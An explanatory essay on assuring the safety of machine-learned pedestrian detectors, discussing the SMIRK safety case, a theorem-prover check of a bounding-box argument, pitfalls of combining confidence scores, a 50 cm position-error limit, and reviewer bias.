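The formula assumes that the reviewers search independently and that all faults are equally easy to find. SMIRK's reviewers looked from different perspectives, which tends to reduce the overlap between their findings and make the estimate too high. A belief they all shared would make it too low. If every reviewer thought that 93% was a reasonable accuracy for a pedestrian detector, none would list it as a fault and the estimate could not include it. Borg and colleagues do not report the estimate they obtained.

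Inspecting the requirements led to two additions. The detector must identify pedestrians of any size and of any appearance. The appearance requirement was especially valuable, because the safety cage later rejected a construction worker far more often than the other pedestrians. But it did not lead to a matching test. The testers reported separate results for distance, speed, partial visibility, sex and age, but not for clothing.

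The paper reports no findings from the inspection of the data specification and no changes to the six performance limits. SMIRK's safety case still cites the inspection as evidence that the requirements are valid. The inspection is evidence that several engineers read the requirements carefully, but it can't replace a calculation that derives the required numbers from the hazard.

All the reviewers worked in automotive research and development and came from the organisations that ran the project. These organisations also took part in the hazard analysis, so the reviewers were unlikely to question its assumptions as an outsider might. Model testing was more independent because the engineers who led it had not developed the model. However, the paper's first three authors, who worked for the two organisations that had developed the model, decided that two of the final system tests had passed.

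An outside assessor would also have trouble finding out which partner contributed what. The industrial partners were very reluctant to be linked to anything that might suggest liability, so the project removed most of the links between partners and their contributions. Borg and colleagues accept that this compromise threatens the validity of their work.

### What a theorem prover found

Reviewers can overlook a missing step because they fill it in without noticing. A theorem prover, a program that checks proofs, can't do that. Cheng and colleagues used one called PVS to check their argument for enlarging a detector's boxes before the planning software receives them. They had measured the necessary enlargement on the training images, and their original argument had two premises:

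- **Training data:** The training data are a faithful approximation of the operational design domain (ODD).
- **Enlargement:** In every training image, the enlarged boxes cover the labels.

They wanted to conclude from these premises that the enlarged boxes cover the pedestrians in every image from the ODD. They translated the statements into logical formulas and found that the conclusion did not follow, because the second premise is about labels, the conclusion is about pedestrians, and nothing connected the two. The gap is easy to miss in ordinary language because engineers often call labels "ground truth".

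To complete the proof, they had to add two premises:

- **Labels:** In every training image, the labels contain the whole pedestrian.
- **Covering:** If A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C.

The proof now has two steps. In the training images, the enlarged boxes cover the labels and the labels cover the pedestrians, so the boxes cover the pedestrians. The premise about the training data then extends this result to the ODD.

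The covering premise is a fact of geometry, but the premise about labels needs evidence. Developers would have to show that annotators never leave an arm or a leg out of a label.

The prover checks only whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Two of the premises are very hard to satisfy. The enlargement premise is false if the detector misses even one pedestrian in the training images, because a missed pedestrian has no box to enlarge.

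The formula for the training data is stronger still, because under it whatever holds for all training images also holds for all images in the ODD. Every training image belongs to the training data, so taken literally, the formula would require every image in the ODD to be a training image, and the car could never see anything new. An assessor could not accept this condition for a real car. Cheng and colleagues call it extremely strong, say they chose it to keep the example easy to understand, and plan to relax it.

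### Why confidence scores can mislead

Some methods give each claim in a safety case a confidence score and combine the scores into one for the top claim. They often use Dempster–Shafer theory, a set of rules for combining uncertain evidence. Cheng and colleagues point out that such a method could give the conclusion a confidence of 100% if their two original premises each had 100%, even though the conclusion doesn't follow from those premises.

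The same problem arises with more realistic scores. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident in the premise about the training data and 98% confident in the one about enlargement. If the premises are independent, the probability that both are true is 93%. If the assessor then discovers that the argument also depends on the labels containing every pedestrian, and is only 50% confident that they do, the probability that all three premises are true is 47%.

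The 93% was therefore only an upper limit on the support the argument could provide. The real figure might be slightly lower or close to zero, and the calculation does not show which. The conclusion could still be true even though the argument would not have shown it, for instance if the enlarged boxes happened to be big enough to make up for the short labels.

Assessors should check that the argument is complete before they combine any scores. Bloomfield and colleagues describe calculating confidence as a research topic. In many situations, they expect developers to deal with each defeater until they no longer consider it a significant source of doubt.

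### Questions about a 50 cm limit

The limit on position error is a good requirement to practise on because two published studies use it. The table compares what an assessor could learn from each.

| Question | Crossing study | SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the number come from? | An assessment that the paper doesn't describe | The crossing study |
| How does the car use the position? | To identify people on or close to the crossing | It brakes on the radar's time to collision and a yes-or-no answer from the camera |
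| What is the sensor, and which direction does the limit cover? | Stereo camera; no direction given | Single camera; no direction given |
| Which conditions does it cover? | UK roads in daylight and varying weather, with the car 50 m from the crossing | Simulated country roads in clear daylight, up to 80 m |
| How good are the labels? | Two rules for box size, but little information on the accuracy of the actual labels | The simulator generates them, and the developers checked a sample |
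| What did the test find? | No test of position | Largest error 12.8 cm |
| What would show that 50 cm is the wrong limit? | Not stated | Not stated |

Both studies clearly answer the question about conditions, and SMIRK also answers the questions about labels and test results, at least for its simulator, but neither study justifies the number itself.

Even simulated labels can be poor. In one image that Borg and colleagues reproduce, a pedestrian is only partly in view. A single pixel below the visible arm probably made the label much taller, so the detector's smaller box had an intersection over union (IoU) of only 0.3 with it.

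The test's largest error of 12.8 cm almost certainly covers only sideways position. At 80 metres, one pixel of SMIRK's camera corresponds to about 9 cm sideways, so an accuracy of 12.8 cm across the road is plausible. That accuracy is not plausible along the road if the distance comes from the image, because an adult at 80 metres is about 19 pixels tall, and an error of one pixel in that height would change the calculated distance by about four metres.

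If the testers measured position error only for correct detections, the detector may have been unable to fail the test. They counted a detection as correct only if its IoU with the label was at least 0.5. Such a box can be off-centre by at most half the label's width, which happens when the box is twice as wide as the label and shares its left or right edge. The largest possible sideways error is therefore 25 cm for a person 50 cm wide and 45 cm for someone in full stride and 90 cm across, so no result could have exceeded 50 cm.

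The position of the box does matter in SMIRK, but for a different reason. The safety cage checks whether the part of the image inside the box resembles the training images. A box 50 cm to one side of a person 50 cm wide would contain none of the person, so the cage might reject it and the car would not brake. To find a suitable limit, developers could move the boxes sideways in small steps and record when the cage begins to reject pedestrians. The limit might be much stricter than 50 cm.

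An assessor can find a rebutting defeater for the crossing study by Gauerhof and colleagues without running any tests, because a permitted error can put someone close to the crossing outside the zone in which the car stops. To answer this, the developers would have to show that the planning software allows for such errors, or set a tighter limit.

### How reliably do reviewers find flaws?

There is little experimental evidence on this question. *Towards Assessing Necessary Competence* (2014) proposed experiments with aviation regulators to test three hypotheses:

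- Regulators know enough to judge whether a system complies with current standards.
- They do not know enough to compare the strength of different arguments for the same conclusion.
- They do not know enough to judge a safety argument that doesn't rely on compliance with current standards.

According to the paper, the first is almost certainly true in aviation. The third matters most for learned detectors, because existing standards don't specify what recall or position error is acceptable. The paper reports no results. It states that very few regulators would probably take part, and that the experimenters would have to write arguments for which a "right" assessment exists.

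One way to test reviewers would be to plant known flaws in a safety case and count how many each reviewer finds. Measuring a reviewer's success rate precisely would take many flaws, because finding seven out of ten would give a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 93%. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than flaws that developers introduce by accident in arguments they believe are correct.

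Reviewers are likely to miss things for practical reasons. According to *LLMs as Judges*, they may have to search the documents just to work out what the argument is, which can lead to superficial reviews that concentrate on presentation. Most reviewers also know much less about the system than its developers, who may write as if everyone shared their knowledge. SMIRK's team found that newcomers struggled to understand how a detected pedestrian could count as a false alarm, and recommends internal training on this. An outside assessor would need the same explanation to interpret the test results.

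### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that supports their claim and explain away the rest. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has criticised safety cases for this reason, and argues that engineers should look for ways the system could be unsafe.

A safety case can fail even when the project has an independent adviser. The best-known example is the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, and that a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway had undermined the work.

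SMIRK shows signs of a milder problem. Borg and colleagues say they included one data requirement mainly to match the crossing study and to pre-empt questions from safety assessors. Such a requirement makes the safety case look more complete but may not make the system safer.

Supporters of Assurance 2.0 reply that a safety case doesn't have to be one-sided. Bloomfield and colleagues list personal bias as a possible source of doubt about a case, alongside missing hazards and insufficient testing, and the writers have to consider how they could be wrong when they use defeaters and counter-cases. This is a good answer if someone other than the developers writes the counter-case, because developers who overlooked a hazard in the argument will probably overlook it again when they list the defeaters.

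Publishing an argument also lets outsiders challenge it. Someone writing a counter-case against SMIRK, for example, could argue that it misses pedestrians whose clothing differs from that in the training images, and cite the construction worker as evidence.
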